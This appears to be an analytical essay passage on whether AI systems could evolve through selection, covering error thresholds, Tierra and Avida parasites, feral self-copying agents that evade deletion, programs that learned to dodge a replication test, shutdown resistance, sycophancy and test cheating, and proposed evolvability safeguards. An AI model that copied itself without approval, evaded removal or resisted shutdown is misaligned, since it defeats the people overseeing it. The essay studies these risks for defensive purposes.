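Selection also fails when there is too much variation. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that selection can't preserve information above a certain mutation rate, now called the error threshold.

Suppose a sequence has *L* positions, each with a chance *u* of a copying error, and any error destroys the sequence's advantage. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)ᴸ. If intact sequences leave σ times as many copies as damaged ones, they persist only if

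σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1, or approximately u < ln(σ)/L

A program of 80 instructions with a twofold advantage can tolerate about one copying error per 115 instructions, while a virus with 10,000 letters and the same advantage can tolerate only about one per 14,400 letters. Many RNA viruses have error rates not far below their limit, and the antiviral drug molnupiravir works by adding errors.

Random errors are unlikely to push a large model over the threshold. Computers can detect them, and most small changes to a model's parameters do little harm, so few positions count toward *L*. The threshold matters more for agents made of text. If an agent rewrites its instructions for each successor, a trait with advantage *a* that survives each rewriting with probability *q*, and that no agent reinvents, spreads only if (1 + a)q > 1. A trait with a 5 percent advantage must survive more than 95 percent of rewritings,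 while one with a 100 percent advantage must survive more than half. Loose paraphrasing could therefore erase a slightly useful trait faster than selection could spread it. An agent that understood why the trait was useful could prevent this by deliberately keeping it.

### Where new variants could come from

Since copying errors would supply so little, inherited differences among feral systems would have to come from elsewhere.

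- **Fine-tuning.** People train many versions of the same model, add adapters (small sets of extra parameters) and merge the parameters of several models. bturtel, in *Darwin’s LLMs*, imagines that one of millions of fine-tuned versions might accidentally learn to back itself up whenever it could. These differences would exist before any system escaped. To add more by the same route, a feral system would need hardware for training as well as for running.
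- **Stored memory.** If a successor receives an agent's notes, it inherits what the agent learned. Rana and Singh cite an agent called Continual Harness that revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Biologists call the inheritance of characteristics acquired during life Lamarckian, as *Instrumental succession* explains.
- **Edits by the system itself.** An agent that can program can rewrite the code around its language model, or look for useful code on the internet. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria and so don't have to wait for the right mutation.

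Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve faster than organisms mainly because edits can be made with foresight, by predicting what they will do, rather than blindly. Suppose an improvement to a 400-bit program requires changing ten particular bits, and none of the changes helps without the others. Among copies with exactly ten random errors, fewer than one in 10^19 would have the right ten. A language model that understood the program could make all ten changes at once.

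Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* shows this kind of variation in Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote the new programs, and each round added one more to the contest. The programs became more robust over successive rounds. This was breeding rather than natural selection, because people set up the contest, but the variation was not random.

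Selection can be blind even when variation is deliberate. An agent might write an edit to itself and launch the edited copy, but whether that copy spreads would then depend only on its success in finding hardware. If every agent worked out the same edit, however, the new trait would become universal through transmission, without selection. A skeptic could then correctly call selection weak, but the risk to people whose computers the agents were using would remain.

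### Tierra and Avida

The best-known evidence about selection among self-copying programs comes from Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray had learned about self-copying code through Core War and added random mutation, according to Stanford University's *TIERRA*. He started with handmade programs that could already replicate, as Ray (1995) describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, and wasn't trying to find out how replication begins.

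The first program, the ancestor, had 80 instructions. It repeatedly measured its own length, copied itself into free memory and started the copy as a separate program. To keep the population going, a "time slicer" divided processor time evenly and a "reaper" removed the oldest programs or those that made the most errors, according to University of Delaware Messenger.

Parasites soon appeared. One common type had only 45 instructions and no copying procedure, so it used its neighbors'. As Ray (1995) explains, 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions served only to form twelve four-instruction markers, which programs used to find their own parts. To copy itself, a program jumped to the nearest marker of the right kind. A parasite that lacked the marker jumped to a neighbor's and ran the copying procedure there, since programs could run one another's code but not overwrite it. The parasite also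 reproduced faster because it had less to copy.

One flipped bit is enough to create this parasite. In the ancestor, the marker at the start of the copying procedure differs by one bit from the marker at the end of the whole program. If that bit flips in the first marker, the program mistakes it for the end marker when measuring its own length, and its offspring lack the copying procedure and anything after it.

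Ray timed his runs by instructions executed, not generations, but a rough calculation shows how quickly such a parasite could appear. The ancestor has 80 instructions of five bits each, or 400 bits. If one copy in 20 has a flipped bit, a population of 700 produces 35 altered copies per generation. One altered copy in 400 has the flip that creates the parasite, so it would arise about once every 11 generations.

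Some hosts became resistant to the parasites. Ray reports that programs later evolved that could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and that cheats then invaded these groups.

Avida, a later system, gives each program its own protected memory, so a program can't simply use its neighbor's copying procedure. To study parasites there, researchers introduced programs designed to infect others. Tierra's spontaneous parasites therefore depended partly on Ray's decision to let programs run one another's code. Programs in Avida earn extra processor time by performing logical operations. Conflict between parasites and their hosts repeatedly led to the evolution of more complex functions, according to The Brighter Side.

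### From short programs to large models

Müller and colleagues conclude from such experiments that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". Tierra supports this for cheating and parasitism. Boudry claims that a desire for dominance takes thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of a complex drive, but Tierra shows that exploiting a neighbor can take a single mutation.

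The analogy to Tierra works poorly for large language models. Tierra's parasite could shed 44 percent of its length and still copy itself because it used a neighbor's code for the functions it had lost. A language model that lost 44 percent of its parameters would probably stop working well. Running a copy of the model also takes more computing resources than making one.

Agents made of text are much more like Tierra's parasites, because they depend on someone else's language model just as the parasites depended on their neighbors' copying procedure. Small mutations in their instructions could matter, and copies that got another user to pay for their requests would have an advantage. But the company running the model can refuse those requests, whereas Tierra's hosts had to evolve resistance.

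Tierra is also weak evidence that feral systems would become more intelligent. Ray reasoned that machine instructions can carry out any computation, so evolving code should be able to reach any level of complexity. But selection won't necessarily produce a complex program just because the instructions can represent one, and the fastest copiers in Tierra were much shorter than their ancestor.

The trio reply that a replicator doesn't need to be intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behavior of mammals far more complex than itself. They also argue, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that AI and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. Rabies shows that simple replicators can be dangerous, but the argument about resources is too hasty. It depends on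 the population continuing to grow, and competition for hardware or removal by defenders could stop growth long before it threatened those resources.

### Why removal can breed resistance

If defenders do find feral systems and start deleting them, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's comparison with antibiotics applies directly. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with more food and space. Baker writes in *Battling Evolution to Fight Antibiotic Resistance* that resistance to a new antibiotic usually appears within four years, and doctors reported resistance to penicillin even before its large-scale use began in 1942. *Modifying mosquitoes to suppress disease transmission* extends the point to almost any control method used for long enough.

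How soon resistance appears depends on how much new variation arises. Imagine a million feral copies that triple in number each month before defenders delete 90 percent of them. The population shrinks to 30 percent of its size each month and dies out after about a dozen deletions. Before then, it makes about 2.9 million new copies. The table shows how many of these new copies would be resistant, meaning that the deletions miss them.

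| Chance that a new copy is resistant | Expected number of resistant copies |
|---|---|
| Zero (exact copying) | 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 29 |

In the first two cases, deletion almost certainly works, although it misses a tenth of the copies each time. In the last case, it almost certainly fails, because a few dozen resistant copies would go on tripling. Imperfect control can therefore be enough against exact copies. It was enough against smallpox, which health workers eradicated without vaccinating everyone.

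But feral agents might be able to adapt without waiting for a lucky error. An agent could notice that its copies were disappearing, look for the cause and move somewhere safer. If one copy in 100,000 did this and passed on the method, the last row of the table would describe the population. The antibiotic argument is much more convincing for agents that can revise themselves than for systems that only copy their files.

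Software can evolve a way around a filter even without foresight. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) recounts an example from Avida. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Replication rates leveled off but then rose again, because programs had evolved that did not replicate when they received the test environment's inputs.

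Ofria changed the test inputs to match those of the main environment. Programs then evolved that used random numbers to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by chance. The test had favored programs that evaded it, as the trio would predict, but Ofria finally stopped the evasion by measuring replication in the main environment itself.

Defenders also have some choice about how strongly they select for resistance. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports that in farming, using chemicals to contain a pest instead of eradicating it can slow or even halt resistance, because the remaining susceptible pests compete with the resistant ones. It also finds that containment sometimes fails faster than the standard treatment. For feral AI, containment would mean deliberately leaving some copies running, which would help only if they competed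 with the resistant ones for the same hardware. Switching between detection methods seems more practical, much as changing an insecticide can restore control.

### Malware as a precedent

Boudry accepts the antibiotic argument. He thinks self-replicating AI will probably escape eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, and would then be very hard to eliminate completely. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. His main evidence is computer viruses. Hackers gain a temporary advantage with each new virus, but defenders catch up long before every computer is infected.

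Boudry calls malware a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software. We can learn a lot from it about how software spreads but little about how software evolves, because malware improves mostly when people rewrite it. Some viruses alter their own code, but usually to disguise the same program, so the changes don't accumulate into new abilities.

The malicious program WannaCry spread across the world in 2017 until a researcher stopped it by registering a web address that it checked before running. Within days, versions appeared with a different check or none. These versions resisted the control measure, but people had created them by editing the program.

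The human role partly strengthens Boudry's argument. Programmers have been deliberately improving malware for decades, which should be more effective than waiting for random mutations, and the internet still works. But most of them want money or secrets, and a criminal who destroyed the internet would lose his income. Their number and working hours also limit how many versions they can write. Feral agents able to find new security flaws would not have that limit, since every copy could do the programmer's work. Malware therefore shows that blind variation in simple programs is manageable, but it is much weaker evidence about replicators that can program.

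Boudry also argues from biology that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal over time. A reader of his blog suggested that AI closely tied to people would likewise do better by not harming them. But the same reader pointed out that pathogens tend to be most harmful just after they jump to a new host, and feral AI would be new to its environment. A parasite can also cause a disaster without threatening its host's survival.

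The reader's comparison with feral dogs is more promising. Dogs that breed without human control still behave more like pets than like wolves, because their ancestors were pets. A feral AI would also descend from a domesticated one, and exact copying would preserve its trained habits as well as any harmful traits. But the systems that escape may not be typical. If a model escaped because its training against unauthorized copying had failed, its copies would inherit that failure.

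Boudry relies on docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones. The defenders would have some advantages, including legal access to hardware, the cooperation of network owners and far more copies. He uses this to answer the objection that humans drove several large animals to extinction. Those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas humans would have domesticated AI competing against feral AI. He therefore sees a threat to humanity's existence only if a rogue system improved too quickly for anyone to respond.

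This is his strongest answer, but it only works if the defenders are both capable and obedient. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still under the company's control, so a defender with similar skills could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent. A defender that copied the attackers' methods to find them would also need especially good checks on how it used those methods.

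### The "Wuhan moment"

The two sides disagree more about how close this situation is. After a passage about self-replication and uncontrolled evolution, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked, "Are we getting closer to a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions?" Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been completely domesticated. He thought that by making the comparison, they implicitly conceded that dangerous traits take a long time to evolve.

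Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They agree that the virus evolved in animals before it reached people and that evolvable AI may be only in its earliest stages. They said they drew the comparison because scientists knew all the conceivable routes to new diseases of this kind before the pandemic, and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

Boudry was not persuaded. He wrote that a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have reduced the risk. He also doubted that anyone had known all the routes to a pandemic, since many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source. He expects it to be equally hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble.

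Boudry is right that the trio overstate what scientists knew, but a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't eliminate a risk. His point about prediction also supports caution, because people who can't tell which feral systems would be dangerous have more reason to prevent all of them.

His original objection is sound about evolution but less so about danger. A virus has no designer, so it can acquire the ability to spread only through selection. AI systems acquire skills through training, including the ability to break into computers, so they don't need a long history in the wild to be good at spreading. Such a history could, however, give them a tendency to use those skills to reproduce.

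### Thresholds for evolvability

In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed that developers add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing safety checks to detect that tendency before it develops. The assessment would cover five properties of the system around a model.

1. **Replication.** The system can start new instances of itself without a person's help.
2. **Heredity.** Prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist from one instance to the next.
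3. **Variation.** The system can change what it passes on, for example by rewriting its code, fine-tuning itself or merging models.
4. **Selection.** Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales or the evasion of controls affect which variants continue.
5. **Access.** The system can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's internal processes.

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth indicates whether the process could spread beyond the laboratory. Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and adapters. A developer that found a harmful trait could then look up which other agents had inherited it.

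Rana and Singh propose conditions for releasing a system. It could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. Agents would run in isolated environments, with independent logs of their riskier actions. Tests planned in advance would check that the agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

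The proposal is useful because it separates evolvability from intelligence. A modest agent that rewrites and relaunches itself would score higher than a very capable model with no memory and no way to start copies. But the letter doesn't specify how many of the five properties are too many. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least three of them (heredity, variation and selection), yet it ran safely in isolation.

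Most of the conditions are also prohibitions rather than measurements. One possible threshold is an average of one unapproved successor per copy. Below that, the population dies out unless the copies change. Developers could also measure how reliably a change in one copy reappears in its successors, since a trait that rarely survives copying can't build up. They would have to estimate both numbers in closed tests before release, because their lineage records would end at the first copy that escaped.

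## Where comparisons with biological evolution mislead

People bring evolution into the debate about AI in two ways. Hendrycks describes a real process of selection among AI systems. Other writers use human evolution as an analogy for training and draw conclusions from it about the goals a trained model will have.

Either argument can fail while the other holds. If the world had only one laboratory, which trained one model and never replaced it, selection would have no population to act on, but the model could still have picked up goals that its developers didn't want, as the analogy predicts. If training always gave developers exactly the model they asked for, the analogy would be wrong, but some companies might still ask for ruthless agents and take business from more careful rivals, who would then copy them. Refuting the analogy therefore doesn't answer Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich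 do answer him, but they say little about whether training produces the intended goals.

### Evolution as an analogy for training

The best-known version of the analogy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, begins with squirrels. In principle, a squirrel could want only to pass on its genes and store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring. But that squirrel would have to understand winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain capable of that. An urge to hide nuts could evolve much more easily, so squirrels have that urge and store nuts without planning for winter.

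Animals have urges to pursue proxies for the outcomes that selection favored, and these proxies can fail when conditions change. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food, but now leads people to food that harms them.

The argument then carries this over to AI.

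1. Training strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces the rewarded behavior.
2. That mechanism is often a proxy for what the developers want, such as a drive to flatter users where the developers wanted a wish to help them.
3. In training, the proxy and the intended goal mostly lead to the same behavior, so developers can't easily tell which one they have.
4. A much more capable model will have new ways to satisfy the proxy, and these may not help anyone.

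Soares gave a short version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that even if a model mostly does what people want during training, it doesn't follow that a smarter version would do anything like it. None of the argument's four steps requires models to compete or multiply.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the analogy in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay partly to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. Their main objection is that evolution has much coarser control over an animal's mind than gradient training has over a model. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life, while gradient training adjusts the parameters that produce the model's behavior.

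The genome can specify the brain's wiring only coarsely. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits per letter, while a human brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain, it could supply only about one bit for every 17,000 connections, and learning has to determine the rest. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. It is unsurprising if the final network has quirks that nobody could predict from the outer goal, but this is weak evidence about a network that developers train directly.

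Some skeptics think human learning is a better comparison for gradient training, because both directly change the connections between neurons. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. In their view, training usually has its intended result.

The objection about control is correct, but it doesn't remove the second and third steps of the argument. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* points out that training data can be ambiguous between being helpful and getting people to say that you are helpful. Suppose raters give a point to the answer they prefer in each of 1,000 conversations. They prefer the helpful answer in 990 and flattery in the other ten. A model that aims to help earns 990 points, and a model that aims to please earns 1,000. Both earn the same points in the 990 conversations, so the ratings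 can't distinguish them there, however many parameters the training program can adjust. In the other ten, only the model that aims to please earns points. Finer control makes the model fit the ratings more closely, including the ten mistakes. If the raters marked down flattery, the same control would favor the model that aims to help.

Human learning is also a less reassuring comparison than it looks. Children learn to love sweets because of the taste, regardless of the effect on their health. Medieval European merchants grew up with a ban on lending at interest, yet they devised contracts that paid interest under other names. They may well have believed that charging interest was wrong, but that belief didn't reliably control what they did.

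The two sides also disagree about what current models show. Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviors such as blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme sycophancy as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviors are all rare and recognizably human. That is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it offers limited reassurance. One reader of their essay replied that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

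Critics also call the theory unfalsifiable, because its supporters dismiss friendly behavior as something the model learned to display in training. By that reasoning, they say, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. The complaint is sound where the theory concerns only future superintelligence, but the analogy also predicts that present models will tend to please people when that conflicts with helping them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this prediction, while OpenAI's quick correction is consistent with the critics' view that developers can find and fix such faults in successive versions.

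This ability to correct mistakes is another difference from evolution, since nobody was watching early humans and adjusting their desires. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections stop working once an AI is strong enough to resist them, so the last correction before then has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period before that point in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. The two sides disagree about whether the most important faults will appear during that period. Human evolution provides no evidence on this, because no one was trying to correct it.

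Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that they expect any method of growing a superintelligence to go wrong somehow, including methods with no parallel in biology. This protects their conclusion from objections about genomes and gradients, but the conclusion then needs other support. If the details of evolution don't matter, examples such as squirrels and sugar can illustrate the claim but are weak evidence for it.

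### Borrowed and acquired traits

Comparing biology with actual selection among AI systems raises different problems, one of which is how traits pass between systems. Animals inherit nearly all their genes from their parents, so their lines of descent form a branching tree, but AI developers take ideas from competitors and from older systems that are not direct ancestors of their own. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as this borrowing tangles the lines of descent.

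Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are alarmed by much the same features. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, and Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming".

Both sides can be right, because Boudry and Friederich describe how much of the change selection causes, while the trio describe how fast the whole population changes. The Price equation separates these two quantities. Suppose half the agents in a population know a trick for keeping access to hardware. Those agents leave 1.2 successors on average, and the rest leave 0.8. In one version, agents inherit only from their parents, and in the other, half the new agents that would otherwise lack the trick pick it up from an unrelated agent.

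| Generation | Share with the trick, no borrowing | Share with borrowing | Rise due to selection, with borrowing | Rise due to borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 69% | 93% | 6 points | 7 points |
| 3 | 77% | 98% | 2 points | 2 points |

With borrowing, nearly all agents have the trick after three generations. But selection causes only about 18 points of the rise, and its effect fades quickly because few agents without the trick remain. An observer who counted only selection would miss the other 30 points.

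Bacteria are a good reason not to be reassured when a system differs from the paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that bacteria are further from that case than animals are, because genes often pass between unrelated bacteria. Yet bacteria become resistant to drugs very quickly, partly because a resistance gene that arises in one species can spread to others. Gene exchange can also bring useful genes from separate lines together in one cell. Without it, every mutation would have to arise in turn within each line.

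However, borrowing can spread mistakes as well as improvements. If one laboratory finds a better way to stop its agents from exceeding their authority, its competitors can adopt it within weeks, and no line of models has to die out first. But if ten laboratories download the same flawed training data, their otherwise unrelated models may all end up with the same flaw. This weakens the safety that Boudry sees in having many different breeders.

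Inheriting acquired traits also lets AI systems change without selection. When a rat learns a maze, its offspring must still learn it for themselves, but a company can carry what one model learned into the next version. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current AI systems as showing "persistence without descent". They accumulate improvements through retraining even though they don't reproduce, and Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, considers this process non-Darwinian. Skeptics can reasonably cite it as change without selection. But retraining lets bad habits accumulate as well as good ones, whereas most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

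### What the evolving individual is

It is usually easy to identify an individual rabbit and tell when it has offspring. With AI, several kinds of thing could count as the individuals in a population. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry include systems whose components, learning rules or deployment conditions evolve, which leaves open what counts as an individual. The choice matters because a trait that helps one kind of individual spread may not help another.

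| Possible individual | How it leaves successors | What helps it spread |
|---|---|---|
| A model's parameters | People copy the file or train a new model from it | Low running costs and many uses |
| A running agent | A user, or the agent itself, starts another with its memory | Finding work and keeping access to hardware |
| A product line | The company releases a new version | Sales and good ratings |
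| A company | Other firms adopt its software and methods | Profit and routines that are easy to copy |

Whether selection favors resistance to shutdown depends on what counts as the individual. If running agents are the individuals, an agent that avoids shutdown has more time to leave successors. If the parameters are the individuals, shutting down one of a million copies hardly affects them, and customers may prefer a model whose copies stop on command. The parameters would then spread because their copies stop. Similarly, many cells in the body die on schedule, which helps the animal that carries their genes.

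*The Selfish Machine* also points out that when biologists call genes selfish, they mean that genes last for many generations and can be treated as if they were working to spread themselves. Individual organisms don't last long enough to be treated this way, and selfish genes can produce altruistic animals. So even if selection among models produced "selfish" parameters in this sense, the agents running on them would not have to be selfish.

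Drexler doubts that there is a lasting individual. He describes products assembled from many short-lived models and, in *The Resource Frame*, fleet learning, in which many copies of a system work in different places and all receive updates based on the whole fleet's experience. Knowledge and skill persist even if individual copies do not. Drexler argues that a drive for self-preservation would not be useful for such a system's tasks.

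Drexler's description fits many commercial products, but companies also sell agents that are much more like individuals, because they keep their own memory and work on one customer's projects for months. His argument shows that a capable AI system doesn't have to be an individual, but it doesn't establish how many developers will build individual-like agents anyway.

Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg suggest that the individual might come to include people. Separate individuals have become parts of a larger one several times in the history of life. For example, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports their idea that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on them as a unit. The Max Planck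 Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs they see, such as AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

Selection can act on a combination only if it leaves offspring that resemble it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that rules imposed from outside can make this happen, and illustrates the point with bacteria.

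1. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains. The strains were identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so an even mixture looked yellow.
2. Every 48 hours, they picked the 30 wells closest to yellow and discarded the rest.
3. They moved two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen well into fresh wells, so that every surviving community had two offspring.
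4. In a comparison group, they picked the 30 wells at random.

The green strain of bacteria grew slightly faster and, after 35 rounds, had completely taken over the randomly chosen communities, while the communities that the researchers chose for their color were still mixed. The bacteria could not reproduce as a group, but choosing communities by color made them units of selection and outweighed the green strain's advantage within them. This is encouraging for skeptics, since a rule about which AI products may continue could likewise hold back a trait that spreads among running agents, provided someone applies the rule in every round.

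Rainey thinks that societies could do the same with people and AI. If each child received an AI system copied from the ones its parents used, families would have different combinations of human and AI, which their children would inherit. The argument is coherent as biology, but selection would be extremely slow. At 25 years per human generation, a combination with a 5 percent advantage would take about 4,700 years to spread from 1 to 99 percent of the population.

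Companies could change much faster. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. They could if a company's routines, training methods and decisions were stored in an AI system that others could copy into new firms. Those firms would recruit their own staff, and markets would favor the combinations that best reproduced themselves. Rainey expects such companies to choose and keep people partly for how well they comply with the AI system's decisions.

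This possibility is a problem for Boudry and Friederich, who rely on people to choose which AI systems spread. If a company hires and promotes people who go along with its AI, those making the choices will become less likely to reject it. Owners, customers and regulators outside the company could still reject it. Rainey describes a mechanism but cites no company that works this way, so for now it is only a reason to look at whole organizations as well as models.

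### Where the survival drive comes from

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich cite the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2019, for the view that AI has no reason to develop a humanlike drive for dominance because natural selection didn't produce AI. On this view, people expect intelligent machines to want power because the intelligent creatures they know happen to want it. Intelligent aliens might well be dangerous, since they or their makers would have evolved, but they would be no guide to the machines we build.

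Drexler supports this view in *The Resource Frame*, arguing that survival shaped all of an animal's abilities but not those of an AI system. This explains why intelligence and a survival drive go together in animals, and why a machine could have the first without the second. It removes one reason to expect the drive in AI, but an AI could get something similar without an evolutionary history. Instrumental convergence is one route, and Drexler names others, including reinforcement learning, imitation of human text, and designs that keep a system working toward lasting goals. He calls the results contingent because they depend on particular choices that developers can change, whereas an evolved drive underlies everything an animal does.

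That distinction helps someone who has found the problem and can retrain the model, but it matters less to someone facing an agent that resists shutdown, whatever the cause of the resistance. Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is uneven, because his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one safe way to build such systems. He is right if the question is whether safe AI is possible. But the amount of risk depends on which designs companies choose, and a single unsafe one could do a great deal of harm.

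The argument from history would also stop applying if AI systems copied themselves without approval and competed for many generations, because they would then have an evolutionary history of their own.

### A test for comparisons

A comparison with biology supports a claim about AI only if the AI case has the feature that produces the outcome in biology. If that feature is missing, the outcome might still come about in some other way.

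One comparison that makes people worry about selection is with the merger that produced complex cells. One microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that people could likewise end up essential but subordinate, and that having invented AI would not protect them.

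Joint reproduction produced this outcome. Once the two partners could leave descendants only together, selection acted on the whole cell, and a mitochondrion could lose its independence without harming the cell. People and AI systems don't reproduce together. A person can change assistants or stop using one, and children are not born with their parents' software. The comparison therefore fails for individual people at present. It would become much stronger if societies adopted the inheritance rule that Rainey imagines, or if companies began to multiply by copying an AI system that ran them. People could still become dependent on AI in the meantime, but the mitochondrion's history would not be evidence that they will.

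Skeptics also draw comparisons with biological evolution. At the end of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich suggest that blind natural selection is losing influence over life on Earth as intelligence spreads. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, and people now control much of the breeding. In many countries, infant deaths and then birth rates have fallen, so fewer people die before they can have children. Boudry and Friederich extend the trend to superintelligent AI, which they expect to plan its own successors, though they call this reasoning tentative.

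Farmers weakened selection by controlling which animals bred, and human families weakened it by having few children and keeping most of them alive. Intelligence alone didn't weaken selection in these cases. Something also had to limit the number of offspring or determine which of them reproduced. A laboratory that controls all copies of its models meets this condition, and so would a single AI system with no rivals.

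A population of competing AI systems might not control its own makeup, however intelligent its members were. Suppose 100 systems each plan their own successors with perfect foresight. Ninety-nine decide to make one copy after a month and then retire, and one decides to make two and retire. If every copy does the same as its predecessor, the descendants of that one system outnumber the others 128 to 99 after seven months. No one chose this mix, even though every system chose its successors deliberately. To prevent it, the systems would have to agree on a limit on copying and enforce it, or people would have to impose one.
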